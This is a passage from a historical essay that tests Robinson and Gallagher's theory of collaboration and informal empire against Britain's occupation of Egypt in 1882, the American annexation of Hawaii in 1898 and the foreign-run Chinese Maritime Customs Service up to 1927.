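Ahmed Urabi, a colonel from an Egyptian village, served in an army whose senior officers were mostly Turks and Circassians. In September 1881 he led troops to Khedive Tewfik's palace and forced Tewfik to dismiss his ministers and summon a chamber of deputies. Landowners, religious conservatives and constitutional reformers supported the movement for different reasons. The chamber wanted to vote on the half of the budget that was not pledged to the debt. The European controllers objected because the deputies could then have cut the salaries of European officials. In January 1882 Britain and France publicly promised to uphold the khedive, which pushed the chamber and the officers closer together. By February Urabi was minister of war.

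British and French warships arrived off Alexandria in May. On 11 June a riot there killed about fifty Europeans and many Egyptians. A month later the British admiral demanded that Urabi's men stop strengthening the harbour forts, and then bombarded the forts. The French squadron had left, and France's parliament refused to pay for an expedition. Tewfik sided with the British and declared Urabi a rebel. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Urabi then obtained a ruling from the scholars of al-Azhar, the mosque and university in Cairo, that condemned Tewfik as a traitor to his country and religion. In August a British army landed at the canal, and on 13 September it destroyed Urabi's forces at Tel el-Kebir.

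The British government had meant to restore the khedive and withdraw, but its officials ran Egypt through his ministers for decades. According to *Egypt's Occupation*, the officials made economic development their first priority. Britain did not declare a protectorate until 1914.

### How foreign control ruined the khedive

Robinson and Gallagher thought the khedive had depended on several sources of loyalty, and that foreign financial control had deprived him of nearly all of them. The Sultan's deputy could command obedience as a defender of Islam, but Tewfik owed his throne to European governments and looked to his people like a "Christian puppet". Creditors had taken his family's wealth. Higher land taxes and the end of tax exemptions turned the landlords against him, and cuts in military spending made the army rebellious. By 1881 the foreigners were working through a ruler few Egyptians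 would obey.

The invasion then removed what authority was left, because British troops broke up the Egyptian army and exiled the leaders with a popular following. Tewfik could not have kept order if the British had left. Gallagher and Robinson quote Gladstone's gloomy summary: "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government."

The evidence from Egypt supports this part of their explanation well. Robinson's later theory predicts that collaborators lose their following after foreign demands rise, and the groups that turned against the khedive were largely those that had paid for the settlement with the creditors. The ruling from al-Azhar also shows how little religious authority he had left by the summer of 1882.

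But financial control did not have this effect everywhere. Tunçer (2015), in *Political Control and Military Conquest*, treats Egypt as an exception among the countries in his book. The Ottoman Empire, Greece and Serbia also defaulted and came under international financial control, yet none of them became a colony as a result. The foreign-run Ottoman debt administration, founded in 1881, collected more than a quarter of the state's revenue, whereas Egypt's creditors had first claim on about half. Foreigners had also served in Egypt's cabinet. Perhaps the khedive fell because the creditors demanded so much of him. But Egypt also had the canal, so the comparison can't show whether Britain would have invaded a less valuable country in the same condition.

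### Was Egypt in anarchy?

Robinson and Gallagher wrote that by 1881 Egypt was "on the verge of anarchy". Schölch, a German historian who had already published a book on the Egyptian crisis, found no anarchy there. He complained of many factual errors in their account of Egypt's internal affairs and blamed British officials in Cairo for making the country look ungovernable.

Schölch considered Auckland Colvin, the British controller, the driving force. Colvin also wrote about Egypt for the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London newspaper, and so could influence public opinion about a crisis that threatened his own post. Schölch thought Edward Malet, the British consul-general, was too weak to have a policy of his own. On 17 May 1882 Malet assured London that the Egyptian nation was anxious for an end to Urabi's "military despotism". In October, after the war, he called Urabi "the acknowledged leader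 of the people against armed Christian intervention". Another story sent to England claimed that Urabi personally directed the torture of Circassian officers every evening. Schölch asks why the supposed victims did not make this their main accusation at Urabi's trial.

The evidence favours Schölch on this point. Egypt was still paying its foreign debt in the spring of 1882. The canal stayed open until August, when the British closed it briefly to land their own troops. The worst violence against Europeans came only after the warships had arrived.

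Britain could still have lost its influence over an orderly country, though. Three times between February 1881 and May 1882, the army forced Tewfik to change his ministers or reinstate one. The ruler whom Britain and France had chosen could no longer deliver what they wanted, so collaboration had broken down in Robinson's sense. Britain still had an Egyptian government to deal with, but it had lost control to a rival one.

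Britain could therefore have tried to bargain with Urabi. Wilfrid Blunt, an English poet who had befriended him, wrote to Gladstone that Egypt was still ready "to come to terms with England" and protect its road to India. He added that England must "keep within the limits of her jurisdiction" (quoted in Yıldızeli, 2019, *An Analysis of the British Invasion of Egypt (1882)*). Blunt was a partisan, and Urabi might not have been able to keep such a promise. But if Robinson's theory is right, an outside power should try a new collaborator before it takes over, and the British government never seriously tried this one. Prejudice was probably part of the reason. Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907, later defended the occupation by arguing that "pure Egyptians" were too ignorant to govern themselves.

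### The canal, the bondholders and the cabinet

In *The Victorians and Africa* (1986), Hopkins argued that the causes of the intervention lay in Britain, where governments of both parties had upheld important and growing interests in Egypt since 1876. He rejected the view that Britain had intervened reluctantly to protect the canal from disorder. Weapons and Warfare takes a similar view. It reports that in 1880 Britain took 80 per cent of Egypt's exports and supplied 44 per cent of its imports, and that British investors held most of the long-term debt. It also reports that Gladstone had 37 per cent of his investments in Egyptian stock in 1882, and suggests that he could easily see the creditors' point of view, without accusing him of crude self-interest.

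These interests help explain why a vote on half the Egyptian budget alarmed London even though the bondholders were still getting their money, but they do not show that bondholders decided the policy. William Mulligan's study of the decision, summarized by the ESIL Interest Group History of International Law (2020), gives the main role to Lord Hartington, the secretary for India, and Lord Northbrook, who ran the Admiralty and had been viceroy of India. Together they overturned Gladstone's policy in June 1882. Both thought Egypt important to the security of the empire, though they soon disagreed about using Indian troops and seeking international support. The Alexandria riot helped them by turning Liberal members of Parliament towards intervention.

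Public statements about the canal are less reliable evidence. In 1877 Edward Dicey, a newspaper editor, urged Britain to take control of Egypt to protect the route to India. Gladstone replied, in an article that Schölch quotes, that sending ships round the Cape instead "will hardly make the difference to us between life and death". Yıldızeli cites the historians John Galbraith and Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid-Marsot, who thought ministers stressed the canal in 1882 because Liberals would accept that explanation most easily. Thomas and Toye (2015), in *Arguing about Intervention*, similarly find that the government justified the invasion in terms of good government and regional order and avoided the language of empire.

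Not every British statesman had been reluctant to take territory. *The Partition of Africa* (1964), a review article, quotes an 1877 letter in which Salisbury gave up on defending British interests by propping up the Ottoman dynasty and wanted instead to defend them "in a more direct way by some territorial rearrangement". This need not have meant governing Egypt, and Britain acquired Cyprus the next year. The article also reports MacDonagh's argument that it mattered who was in power. He thought that Gladstone would never have bought the canal shares in 1875, and that Disraeli's personal decision to buy them was a precondition of the later occupation.

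Hopkins is therefore right that the decision to invade needs an explanation in London. His argument is weaker if he means that the whole crisis was caused there, because ministers would have had no Urabi revolt to suppress if the khedive had kept the loyalty of his army and landlords. Robinson and Gallagher also traced the crisis to the spread of European influence in Egypt since the beginning of the century, rather than treating the revolt as purely local (quoted in Stokes, 1969, *Late Nineteenth-Century Colonial Expansion*). Their explanation of the revolt is better supported than their explanation of the invasion. Foreign financial control had destroyed the khedive's authority, but ministers then chose to overthrow the government that was replacing him when they could have bargained with it.

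### From Egypt to the rest of Africa

Between about 1880 and 1900, European powers divided nearly all of Africa among themselves. Robinson and Gallagher argued in *Africa and the Victorians* that the danger of a general Ottoman collapse did more than anything else to start this partition, and that the occupation of Egypt turned the danger into a scramble for territory.

The occupation ended Britain's partnership with France, which sought compensation in West Africa. It also made Britain depend on Germany. Britain could not change the Law of Liquidation without the consent of the other signatories, so Bismarck, the German chancellor, could ask for concessions in return for his support. In 1884 he claimed South West Africa, Togoland and Cameroon. That year, according to Gallagher and Robinson, the Foreign Office decided that Britain's weak position in Egypt made it unwise to compete in West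 Africa. It proposed seeking free-trade guarantees there and territory on the east coast, which mattered more for the defence of India. Later Britain took Uganda and reconquered the Sudan to keep other powers away from the upper Nile, since Egypt's farms depended on the river.

In their chapter *The partition of Africa* (1962), Robinson and Gallagher wrote that the statesmen who drew the new frontiers "had no solid belief in African empire". Their argument explains better than trade and investment do why Britain made its greatest efforts in places like Uganda and the Sudan, where British merchants did little business, and gave up claims in West Africa, where they did more.

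The argument works less well for France. The French began to advance inland from Senegal towards the Niger in 1879 and 1880, before the occupation of Egypt. In 1880 the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza signed a treaty with an African ruler near the Congo, and in May 1881 France made Tunisia a protectorate. Tunisia, like Egypt, had borrowed heavily, defaulted and accepted an international financial commission. Britain had largely given up its interests there by the time France sent troops, after raids on the Algerian border. According to the 1964 review, Blunt thought the partition could be dated from the Congress of Berlin in 1878, where he believed the powers had given Tunis to France in return for Britain's acquisition of Cyprus. The review also quotes Edward Blyden, a West African writer and official, who suggested that France's defeat by Prussia in 1871 had prepared the way for its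 expansion in Africa after a decade of recovery.

The British occupation of Egypt may still have made France move faster. The French parliament ratified Brazza's treaty in November 1882, when resentment over the occupation was fresh. This is a much smaller claim than that Egypt set off the whole scramble for West Africa. Colin Newbury took up the dispute in *Victorians, Republicans, and the Partition of West Africa* (1962), a year after the book appeared, and Hopkins later denied outright that the occupation had started the scramble in either West or East Africa. West Africa also had its own troubles, including the crisis in the palm oil trade that Lynn describes.

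The occupation of Egypt explains why Britain gave way to Bismarck but not why he wanted colonies. A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1938 that Bismarck picked a colonial quarrel with Britain to win the friendship of France. His argument partly supports Robinson and Gallagher, since France was more receptive once it had its own quarrel with Britain over Egypt. Other historians have pointed to German merchants who wanted protection on the African coast and to the popularity of colonies in the 1884 elections, neither of which had much to do with Egypt.

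The dispute was also about Lenin, whose theory of imperialism many historians thought the African evidence had disproved. Stokes thought they had attributed to Lenin a theory he did not hold. He quoted a letter in which Lenin dated the start of imperialism to 1898–1900, after most of the partition was over, so Robinson and Gallagher could be right about the 1880s without refuting Lenin.

If Robinson and Gallagher were right that Britain took Uganda to protect its position in Egypt, their explanation of the partition also goes beyond the theory of collaboration. Britain would have taken Uganda whether or not its rulers were willing and able to collaborate.

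## Hawaii: from planter influence to annexation, 1875–1898

The foreigners with the most to lose in Hawaii lived in the islands, and some had grown up there, whereas the bondholders who wanted control of Egypt's finances mostly lived in Europe. In January 1893 a small group of Hawaii's foreign residents overthrew the queen while United States troops were ashore. They offered the country to the United States, which took more than five years to accept.

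Hawaii had been a single kingdom since 1810. It had a constitution, an elected lower house and treaties with the main powers. Protestant missionaries from New England began arriving in 1820. La Croix notes in *Economic History of Hawaii* that they and other foreigners regularly served in the royal cabinet. From 1850, foreigners could own land outright. Some of the missionaries' descendants became sugar planters and lawyers. American influence worked largely through these settlers, the kind of people Robinson thought made the best collaborators.

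### Free sugar for a promise

Between 1850 and 1870 the United States taxed imported sugar at 20 to 42 per cent, which limited how much Hawaii could profitably grow. In the royal election of 1874, sugar interests backed Kalākaua against Queen Emma, who leaned towards Britain. After winning, he immediately sought a trade agreement with the United States.

In January 1875, the two governments signed the *Convention between the United States of America and His Majesty the King* (govinfo). The United States agreed to admit Hawaii's unrefined sugar, rice and some other farm products free of duty, and Hawaii agreed to do the same for a long list of American goods, from boots to machinery. While the treaty lasted, the king could not lease or give any port or territory to another power, or offer another country the same exemptions from duty. The treaty took effect in 1876 for seven years, after which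 either side could end it with a year's notice.

The US government cared more about the promise than the trade. The economist Frank Taussig, in a chapter reprinted as Econlib's *Hawaii*, wrote that the treaty's supporters feared Britain would acquire the islands and did not expect sugar growing to expand much. But Hawaii's sugar exports to the United States rose from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890.

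Taussig explained that the treaty was so profitable because Hawaiian planters sold sugar duty-free at a price that included the duty. Most of the sugar Americans ate still came from countries subject to the duty, about two cents a pound, which kept the American price high enough to cover it. American consumers gained nothing, and the Treasury lost revenue. At two cents a pound, the exemption was worth about $420,000 to the planters in 1876 and $4.5 million in 1890.

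The plantations employed 3,921 people in 1872 and 20,536 in 1892. Disease was reducing the Hawaiian population, so the planters brought in Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese workers on contracts that bound them for three to five years. By La Croix's figures, the Hawaiian share of the kingdom's population fell from 91 per cent in 1872 to 45 per cent in 1890.

### Why reciprocity was unstable

La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade and the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom*, argue that the normal operation of the treaty gradually weakened Hawaii's bargaining position. Planters who expected duty-free access to the American market dug irrigation ditches, built mills and hired labourers from overseas. They couldn't move the ditches, and no other market would pay as much for their sugar. But the treaty guaranteed access for only seven years. When it came up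 for renewal in 1883, Hawaii had much more to lose from its ending than in 1876, while the United States had little to lose because it could buy sugar elsewhere and collect the duty. The United States could therefore demand more in return for the same access.

Each planter had good reason to invest because he kept the profits of his own mill. Every new mill also made the kingdom more vulnerable to pressure, but everyone shared that risk. Hawaii could not easily reduce its dependence by bargaining with another country, because the treaty barred it from offering anyone else the same exemptions.

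The United States used its advantage to get the use of Pearl Harbor. Negotiators agreed in December 1884 to extend the treaty, and the Senate added an article about the harbour, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Regarding the Reciprocity Treaty*. The final *Supplementary Convention to limit the duration of the Convention respecting commercial reciprocity* (govinfo) gave the United States the exclusive right to enter the harbour and keep a coaling and repair station there. In return, free trade would continue for at least another seven years. The Senate approved this version in January 1887, but Kalākaua opposed giving up the harbour.

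### The constitution of 1887

That summer the king's opponents rebelled. In *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy*, Andrade describes them as mostly white business and professional leaders, and the king's supporters as mostly Hawaiian. Andrade blames the revolt on several years of economic and political trouble that had sharpened class and racial hostility. In later work, La Croix traces the revolt's origins to the trade treaty and the growth of sugar, according to a summary by the Judiciary History Center in Honolulu. These explanations are compatible, since the treaty had made the king's opponents rich and given them much to protect.

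The rebels had an armed militia, the Honolulu Rifles. Kalākaua asked the American, British and other foreign representatives for help, but they advised him to give in. In July he signed a new constitution, soon known as the "Bayonet Constitution".

The 1887 constitution required the king to act through his cabinet, which only the legislature could dismiss. Voters for the upper house needed $3,000 worth of property or an income of $600 a year, which excluded most Hawaiians. American and European residents could vote without becoming citizens, but Asians could not vote. A pro-American government won the election in September, and in October the king ratified the treaty, including an article that gave the United States exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. The grant went ahead despite a protest that it violated Hawaii's treaty with Britain, which let British warships enter Hawaiian harbours. A diplomatic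 dispatch published by the State Department's Office of the Historian mentions the protest.

Baker's *Benjamin Harrison and Hawaiian Annexation* (1964) reports that the rebels also sought annexation, but that President Grover Cleveland's administration turned them down. Robinson's theory predicts this refusal, because the United States had got the harbour without governing the islands. The king had resisted an American demand, and other people in Hawaii had forced him to accept it. But the new ministers had very little to offer the Hawaiian majority. They relied on the militia and a narrow electorate, and would probably lose power if Hawaiians regained full voting rights.

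### The tariff of 1890

Three years later the United States took away the planters' main reward. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 admitted raw sugar from every country free of duty and paid American growers a bounty of two cents a pound. Hawaiian sugar still entered free, as the treaty required, but now so did sugar from Cuba and Java, and the Hawaiian planters got no bounty.

Econlib's chapter reports a story that the price of sugar in the islands fell in a single day from $100 to $60 a ton, or two cents a pound on a 2,000-pound ton. Hawaii's merchandise exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892. In November 1892 John L. Stevens, the American minister in Honolulu, told Washington that the owners of plantations and mills had lost at least $12 million in two years. He was arguing for annexation, so he had a reason to make the losses sound large. Taussig thought the planters had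 mainly had to give up extravagance and find better methods. The crop did not shrink, so most plantations must still have been able to cover their running costs.

La Croix and Grandy call the tariff opportunistic, meaning that a partner used its freedom of action against the interests of someone who relied on it. Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894*, found that Hawaii hardly figured in the debate on the tariff bill. Congressman William McKinley had promised western voters cheaper sugar, and Secretary of State James G. Blaine wanted to use free sugar to win trade concessions from Latin America.

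Congress therefore probably did not mean to ruin the planters, but Blaine exploited their difficulty afterwards. In 1891, according to Castle, he offered Hawaii's envoy a bounty equal to the American growers'. In return he wanted permanent and exclusive use of Pearl Harbor, advance notice of any treaty with another power, and the right to land troops to restore order. These terms would have made Hawaii almost a protectorate. Kalākaua had died that January, and his sister and successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, rejected the whole proposal.

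### The overthrow of the queen

Liliʻuokalani wanted to end Hawaii's economic dependence on the United States and restore Hawaiians' political rights, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Annexation of Hawaii*. She later wrote that 6,500 of the kingdom's 9,500 registered voters had signed petitions for a new constitution. Her draft would have returned power to the crown, lowered some property requirements and taken the vote from residents who were not citizens. She planned to proclaim it on 14 January 1893 but put it off when her ministers objected. Two days later she announced that she would seek changes only by methods the existing constitution allowed.

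Her opponents had already formed a Committee of Safety, which wanted annexation. Its thirteen members included five Americans, an Englishman and a German. Cleveland told Congress in *Message Regarding Hawaiian Annexation* that the committee asked Stevens for troops on 16 January, then became frightened and asked him to wait until the next day. By Cleveland's account, Stevens refused, and more than 160 men from the warship *Boston* came ashore that afternoon with two pieces of artillery. They took up a position near the palace and the main government building, in a different part of the city from most American homes and businesses.

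On 17 January a member of the group read a proclamation setting up a Provisional Government, which was to last until Hawaii could join the United States. Stevens recognized it within an hour. The queen still had at least 500 armed men and held the palace, the barracks and the police station. She gave way under protest, saying she was yielding to the superior force of the United States.

Cleveland opposed the annexation treaty, so he had an interest in discrediting Stevens, but some of his evidence came from Stevens's files. In a note dated 17 January, the head of the Provisional Government thanked Stevens for recognizing it and admitted that it did not yet hold the police station. In March 1892 Stevens had asked the State Department how far he could depart from the usual international rules if a revolution broke out. Two weeks after the overthrow, he wrote that "the Hawaiian pear is now fully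 ripe."

There is less evidence that the president, Benjamin Harrison, wanted a coup. Baker writes that Blaine, Stevens and Benjamin Tracy, the navy secretary, spent over three years urging Harrison to annex Hawaii, without success. In May 1892 Harrison officially ignored Lorrin Thurston, a lawyer who had come to Washington to seek support for annexation. That December Tracy told an admiral that the government would "be very glad to annex Hawaii". The historian Julius Pratt took this as a sign that the administration was encouraging a revolution, but Baker thought Tracy was speaking only for himself. After the queen was overthrown, Harrison moved quickly and sent the Senate an annexation treaty on 15 February, 32 days after the committee had formed.

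### Five years of delay

Cleveland returned to the presidency in March 1893 and withdrew the treaty before the Senate could vote. He sent James Blount, a former chairman of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, to investigate. In April, after Blount arrived, the American troops left their posts and the American flag came down from the government building.

In his report, submitted on 17 July, Blount blamed Stevens for the overthrow and concluded that most people in Hawaii opposed annexation. Cleveland told Congress that the Provisional Government owed its existence to "an armed invasion by the United States" (reprinted in Sage American History's *Grover Cleveland Opposes Annexation of Hawaii*).

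Cleveland tried to restore the queen on condition that she pardon the men who had overthrown her. She was slow to agree, and when she did, the Provisional Government refused to step down. *Tentative Empire* (Castle 1995) describes a disagreement between Cleveland and his secretary of state, Walter Gresham. Gresham objected to imperialism on principle and was more willing to use force to restore her. Cleveland wanted Hawaii to stay independent but to depend on the United States economically and militarily. He would not fight to put her back on the throne, and in December he left the question to Congress.

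Congress could not agree either. The House condemned Stevens's actions. In the Senate, John T. Morgan, the pro-annexation chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held six weeks of hearings and attacked Blount's report as full of errors. The Senate resolved that the people of Hawaii should decide their own future, which left the Provisional Government in power.

On 4 July 1894 that government declared itself the Republic of Hawaii, with a narrow electorate. Cleveland recognized it in August. That month the American warship at Honolulu left, and Gresham told royalist visitors that the United States would not oppose them if they tried to restore the queen. Royalists rebelled in January 1895, but the Republic defeated them in three days. Cleveland sent the warship back to protect lives and property, with orders not to help either side.

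William McKinley, the author of the tariff, became president in March 1897 and signed a new annexation treaty that June. The men's and women's branches of the Hawaiian Patriotic League collected more than 21,000 signatures on a petition against the treaty, and a delegation took it to Washington in December. The whole Hawaiian population, including children and people of part-Hawaiian descent, was then about 40,000.

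The annexation treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which could mean as many as 60 votes, but by late February 1898 only about 46 senators supported it. The petition gave the treaty's opponents strong evidence that Hawaiians did not want annexation. There were other objections too. American sugar growers disliked the competition, some senators opposed any overseas empire, and others did not want Hawaii's Asian population inside the United States. Even Gresham, who had defended the Hawaiians' right to govern themselves, had argued that people who were not Anglo-Saxon were incapable of self-government.

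The war with Spain, which began in April, changed the politics of annexation. American ships destroyed a Spanish squadron in the Philippines on 1 May, and Hawaii lay on the route there. Supporters of annexation gave up on the treaty, which needed two-thirds of the Senate vote, and proposed a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. The House passed it by 209 votes to 91 and the Senate by 42 to 21. McKinley signed it on 7 July. Many senators did not vote, but exactly two-thirds of those who did were in favour, so the war probably changed some minds as well as giving Congress a reason to use an easier procedure.

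### The planters and their workers

The planters disagreed about annexation, as Taussig acknowledged, even though he thought the root of the movement was the wish to regain a privileged place in the American market. Claus Spreckels, who had done more than anyone to build up the sugar industry, opposed annexation in 1893 mainly because of its effect on the labour supply.

The United States had barred Chinese labourers since 1882 and prohibited employers from importing workers under contract since 1885. In Hawaii the police could arrest a worker who left before his contract ended and return him to the plantation. An agent of the US Department of Labor, whom Taussig quotes, said the arrangement had "all the advantages of slavery without its disadvantages". A planter considering annexation in 1892 had to weigh the American bounty of two cents a pound against the loss of this labour system. Castle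 reports that many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation changed their minds after the tariff ruined their trade.

As Spreckels had predicted, annexation brought the American ban on Chinese labourers to Hawaii, and in 1900 Congress released the existing workers from their contracts. But the planters found Japanese workers instead, agreed among themselves not to bid up wages, and had to grant only moderate increases. By 1908 Hawaii was sending more than a billion pounds of sugar a year to the mainland.

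Lawyers and merchants, who had less reason than planters to worry about contract labour, led the overthrow. Thurston and William R. Castle, who went to Washington for the Provisional Government in 1893, convinced most of Harrison's diplomats that the queen's interference with the constitution had caused the revolution. They had good reason to say this, since defending a constitution sounded better than seeking a sugar subsidy, but the divisions among the planters make their explanation more plausible.

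Congress restored the duty on foreign sugar in 1894, which gave Hawaiian sugar its advantage again. The Republic still kept asking for annexation, which suggests that low sugar prices were not its only reason. Under the renewed treaty, either side could end free trade with a year's notice, so the planters' profits depended on Congress. This supports La Croix and Grandy, who argue that the insecurity of reciprocal trade mattered as well as the losses of 1890 to 1894. But the Republic's leaders also feared another royalist revolt, and annexation would protect them from it.

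### A takeover without a breakdown

In 1898 the Republic was willing and able to deliver what the United States wanted. It honoured the trade treaty and the grant of Pearl Harbor, and had put down a revolt in three days. Robinson's theory would predict that the United States would leave such a government independent, as Cleveland had, but McKinley annexed Hawaii.

A defender of the theory could place the breakdown earlier, between 1891 and 1893, when the queen rejected Blaine's treaty and tried to reduce the settlers' power. But she was still carrying out existing agreements. By Cleveland's account, Honolulu was calm until the marines landed, and there is no sign that Hawaiians had deserted her. Even if her refusal counts as a breakdown, the United States had friendly replacements from January 1893 and annexed the country anyway.

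The theory explains the settlers' discontent better than their response to it. Robinson thought outside powers often ruined their arrangements by giving collaborators too little, which fairly describes the tariff of 1890. But he expected such collaborators to stop cooperating, whereas the settlers sought annexation. Collaborators in their position had reason to ask for formal rule when an informal bargain failed. A king of Awadh or a khedive of Egypt would have lost his throne through annexation, but a settler of American descent could expect to keep his property, sell his sugar freely and live under a government strong enough to protect him from the Hawaiian majority.

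Their request for annexation was not enough, since American governments refused or failed to act on it in 1887, 1893 and 1897. It succeeded only when the United States was fighting in the Philippines. Strategic need does not fully explain annexation either. The United States had held exclusive rights at Pearl Harbor since 1887, but according to Econlib it did no work there while the treaty lasted. Stevens had also told Washington in November 1892 that an alternative to annexation was a customs union, with Pearl Harbor permanently ceded and an unstated American protectorate. He preferred annexation partly because he thought it would be "the cheapest and least embarrassing in the end".

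## The Chinese Maritime Customs Service: a foreign-run office inside a sovereign state

The United States annexed Hawaii when Hawaii's government was stable and eager to cooperate. China's central government lost control of most of its provinces after 1916, yet no foreign power took over the country in the following decade. Foreigners did run one of the most important offices of the Chinese state, the Chinese Maritime Customs Service. From 1854 until about 1950, it calculated the duties merchants owed on foreign trade. Its chief was British until 1943 but worked for the Chinese government.

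### How foreigners came to assess the duties

In 1853 rebels called the Small Swords captured the Chinese walled city of Shanghai and drove out the customs collectors. Foreign merchants still owed the duties fixed by the treaties that had ended the first Opium War. Horowitz explains in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* that foreign diplomats feared the whole treaty system might break down if nobody collected these duties.

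On 29 June 1854 the British, American and French consuls met the taotai, the senior Chinese official at Shanghai. They agreed that each consul would nominate a customs inspector and that the taotai would appoint all three. Brunero, in *Britain’s Imperial Cornerstone in China*, considers the taotai's role token, since the consuls chose the inspectors. But local officials of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, kept the inspectors after the rebels had gone. Foreign traders were less pleased, because Shanghai now enforced the tariff more strictly than other ports.

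In 1859 the Chinese commissioner for foreign affairs at Shanghai appointed Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British vice-consul, as Inspector General of Customs. Lay set out to introduce the Shanghai system in the other ports open to foreigners. It reached Canton that October, while British and French troops occupied the city. From 1861 the service reported to the Zongli Yamen, the new Chinese foreign office in Beijing.

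Lay misjudged his position. While he was in London, the Chinese government asked him to buy steam gunboats for its war against the Taiping rebels. He hired a British naval officer, Sherard Osborn, to command them, and signed an agreement that Osborn would obey the emperor's orders only if Lay passed them on. Prince Gong, head of the Zongli Yamen, complained that China would spend millions "without obtaining an atom of power". The government dismissed Lay in November 1863. The foreign diplomats in Beijing accepted its right to do so, and the gunboats went back to Britain.

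### Hart's service

Lay's deputy, Robert Hart, replaced him and kept the title of Inspector General until he died in 1911. In a circular of 1864 Hart told his staff that the Customs was "a Chinese and not a Foreign Service". He wanted the commissioners, who ran the customs houses, to stay in the background and advise the Chinese superintendent of each port. Hart answered to the Zongli Yamen and was in charge of everyone else in the service, deciding every promotion and transfer.

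Under Hart, the service's officers examined foreign ships' cargoes and assessed the duty, but merchants paid the money to a Chinese customs bank. The service sent its own record of the assessments to Beijing. Horowitz points out that separating assessment from payment left fewer opportunities for corruption and gave the central government a firmer hold on customs revenue than on other taxes. A provincial official could not easily keep part of the money when Beijing already knew how much merchants owed.

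In Robinson's terms, this helped the Qing government keep both of its bargains. Foreign merchants got predictable duties, and the government got money for modern weapons and for reconquering Xinjiang, in the far west, from Muslim rebels.

Foreigners held nearly all the power inside the service. In 1864 it had 12 commissioners: five British, three American, three French and one German. Brunero counts 735 foreigners and 3,471 Chinese on the staff in 1895, and 1,387 foreigners and 12,389 Chinese in 1907. Much of this growth came from the postal service, which Hart had taken on in 1896. The indoor staff handled the paperwork, and commissioners came from its ranks, but its Chinese employees rarely rose above clerk. The outdoor staff, who searched ships and examined cargo, included many foreign former sailors.

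Because of extraterritoriality, the Chinese government could dismiss a British commissioner but could not try him.

The service mattered because it supplied a large part of the government's income. *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service* puts its contribution at 30 to 50 per cent of central revenue. In government accounts that Brunero reproduces, customs provided between 41 and 54 per cent of total receipts in the years ending June 1929 to June 1934. Those totals include borrowed money; without it, customs provided more than half in every year.

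### Lighthouses, letters and loans

Hart's staff took on work that no other Chinese office was equipped to do. They managed harbours, published trade statistics, ran quarantine and organized China's exhibits at world fairs. China Families, a website that reprints the service's staff biographies, credits Hart, his engineer David Henderson and an American sea captain, A. M. Bisbee, with lighting much of the coast. They built four lighthouses of the most powerful class in the early 1880s and others in the 1890s. Bisbee's department also passed weather reports from customs stations to shipowners. Foreign shipping gained most from these services, but Chinese ships also used the lights.

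The service's role in foreign loans changed its position much more. Before 1895 the government borrowed fairly little against customs revenue. After losing a war to Japan, it had to pay an indemnity and raised three foreign loans between 1895 and 1898, totalling nearly £48 million. In 1901 the powers imposed another indemnity, of about £67.5 million, for the Boxer uprising against foreigners. Customs revenue secured the loans and much of this indemnity, so foreign governments now cared a great deal about who ran the service. The British minister in Beijing got the Chinese government to promise that Hart's successor would also be British.

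Chinese officials had their own grievances, among them that Hart had made no serious effort in forty years to bring Chinese into senior posts. In 1906 the government moved the Customs from the foreign ministry to a new revenue bureau, which reduced the service's influence. Foreign diplomats protested, but the government held firm and Hart kept quiet. Despite its debts, Beijing could still reorganize the service against the wishes of the powers.

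### From assessing money to holding it

Hart died in September 1911, and Francis Aglen, another Briton, succeeded him. Less than a month later a revolt at Wuchang set off the revolution that ended the Qing dynasty. Many provinces with customs houses declared independence, and the imperial officials who had handled the customs money fled. If the new provincial governments kept the money, China would default on its foreign debts.

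Aglen reached an agreement with the desperate government in Beijing and the foreign diplomats. The Customs would go on working as one organization in every province, whoever controlled the province, and would now collect the duties itself. Each commissioner took charge of the money at his port, deducted the running costs and sent the rest to the Inspector General's account in Shanghai, weekly from the larger ports. Aglen deposited the money in a British, a German and a Russian bank and paid the foreign creditors, and the Chinese government received only what remained. By the 1920s the British bank, the Hongkong and Shanghai, held all the deposits.

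An official who holds tax revenue can refuse to hand it over, while one who only assesses the tax can just report that money is missing. Aglen understood this. Shortly before his dismissal, when Chinese ministers were pressing him for loans, he wrote, "No money that I control can be got without my signature."

Holding the money also drew the service into Chinese politics, because somebody had to decide who received the surplus. Aglen helped finance Yuan Shikai, the first president of the Republic, who made himself a dictator. After Yuan died in 1916, regional warlords fought for power, but Aglen kept dealing with whichever government held Beijing, even though it had little authority elsewhere. In 1923 Sun Yat-sen, who led a rival government in Canton, demanded a share of the customs revenue, which the previous government there had received, and threatened to take over the Canton customs house.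 Foreign warships gathered to protect it, and Sun did not get the money.

In a 1922 letter, Aglen called the Customs an *imperium in imperio*, a state within a state. He thought it was practically independent in financial matters and ultimately depended on the foreign powers, not the Chinese government. The naval demonstration at Canton the next year supported this view, but his own dismissal in 1927 counted against it.

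### How China took the service back

By early 1927 the warlord Zhang Zuolin dominated the government in Beijing, which wanted Aglen to collect extra taxes on trade at every port. Aglen resisted and went to Shanghai to consult bankers. The British minister, Miles Lampson, repeatedly urged him to return to Beijing and defend himself, but he stayed away. On 1 February the government announced his dismissal.

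Aglen had warned that removing him would have very serious consequences and expected the Chinese banks in Shanghai to demand his return, but they did not. Lampson and the other foreign diplomats protested, but the only concession was that Aglen formally kept his title for a year while on leave. "In old days one could have thumped the table, mobilized the fleet," Lampson remarked of Britain's weaker position in China.

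Aglen had chosen Arthur Edwardes to succeed him, and Lampson supported Edwardes. But the Guomindang, the Nationalist party that Sun had founded, was conquering the country from the south. It set up a government in Nanjing in April 1927 and drove Zhang out of Beijing the next year. Its leaders disliked Edwardes and preferred Frederick Maze, Hart's nephew, who had worked well with them as commissioner at Shanghai.

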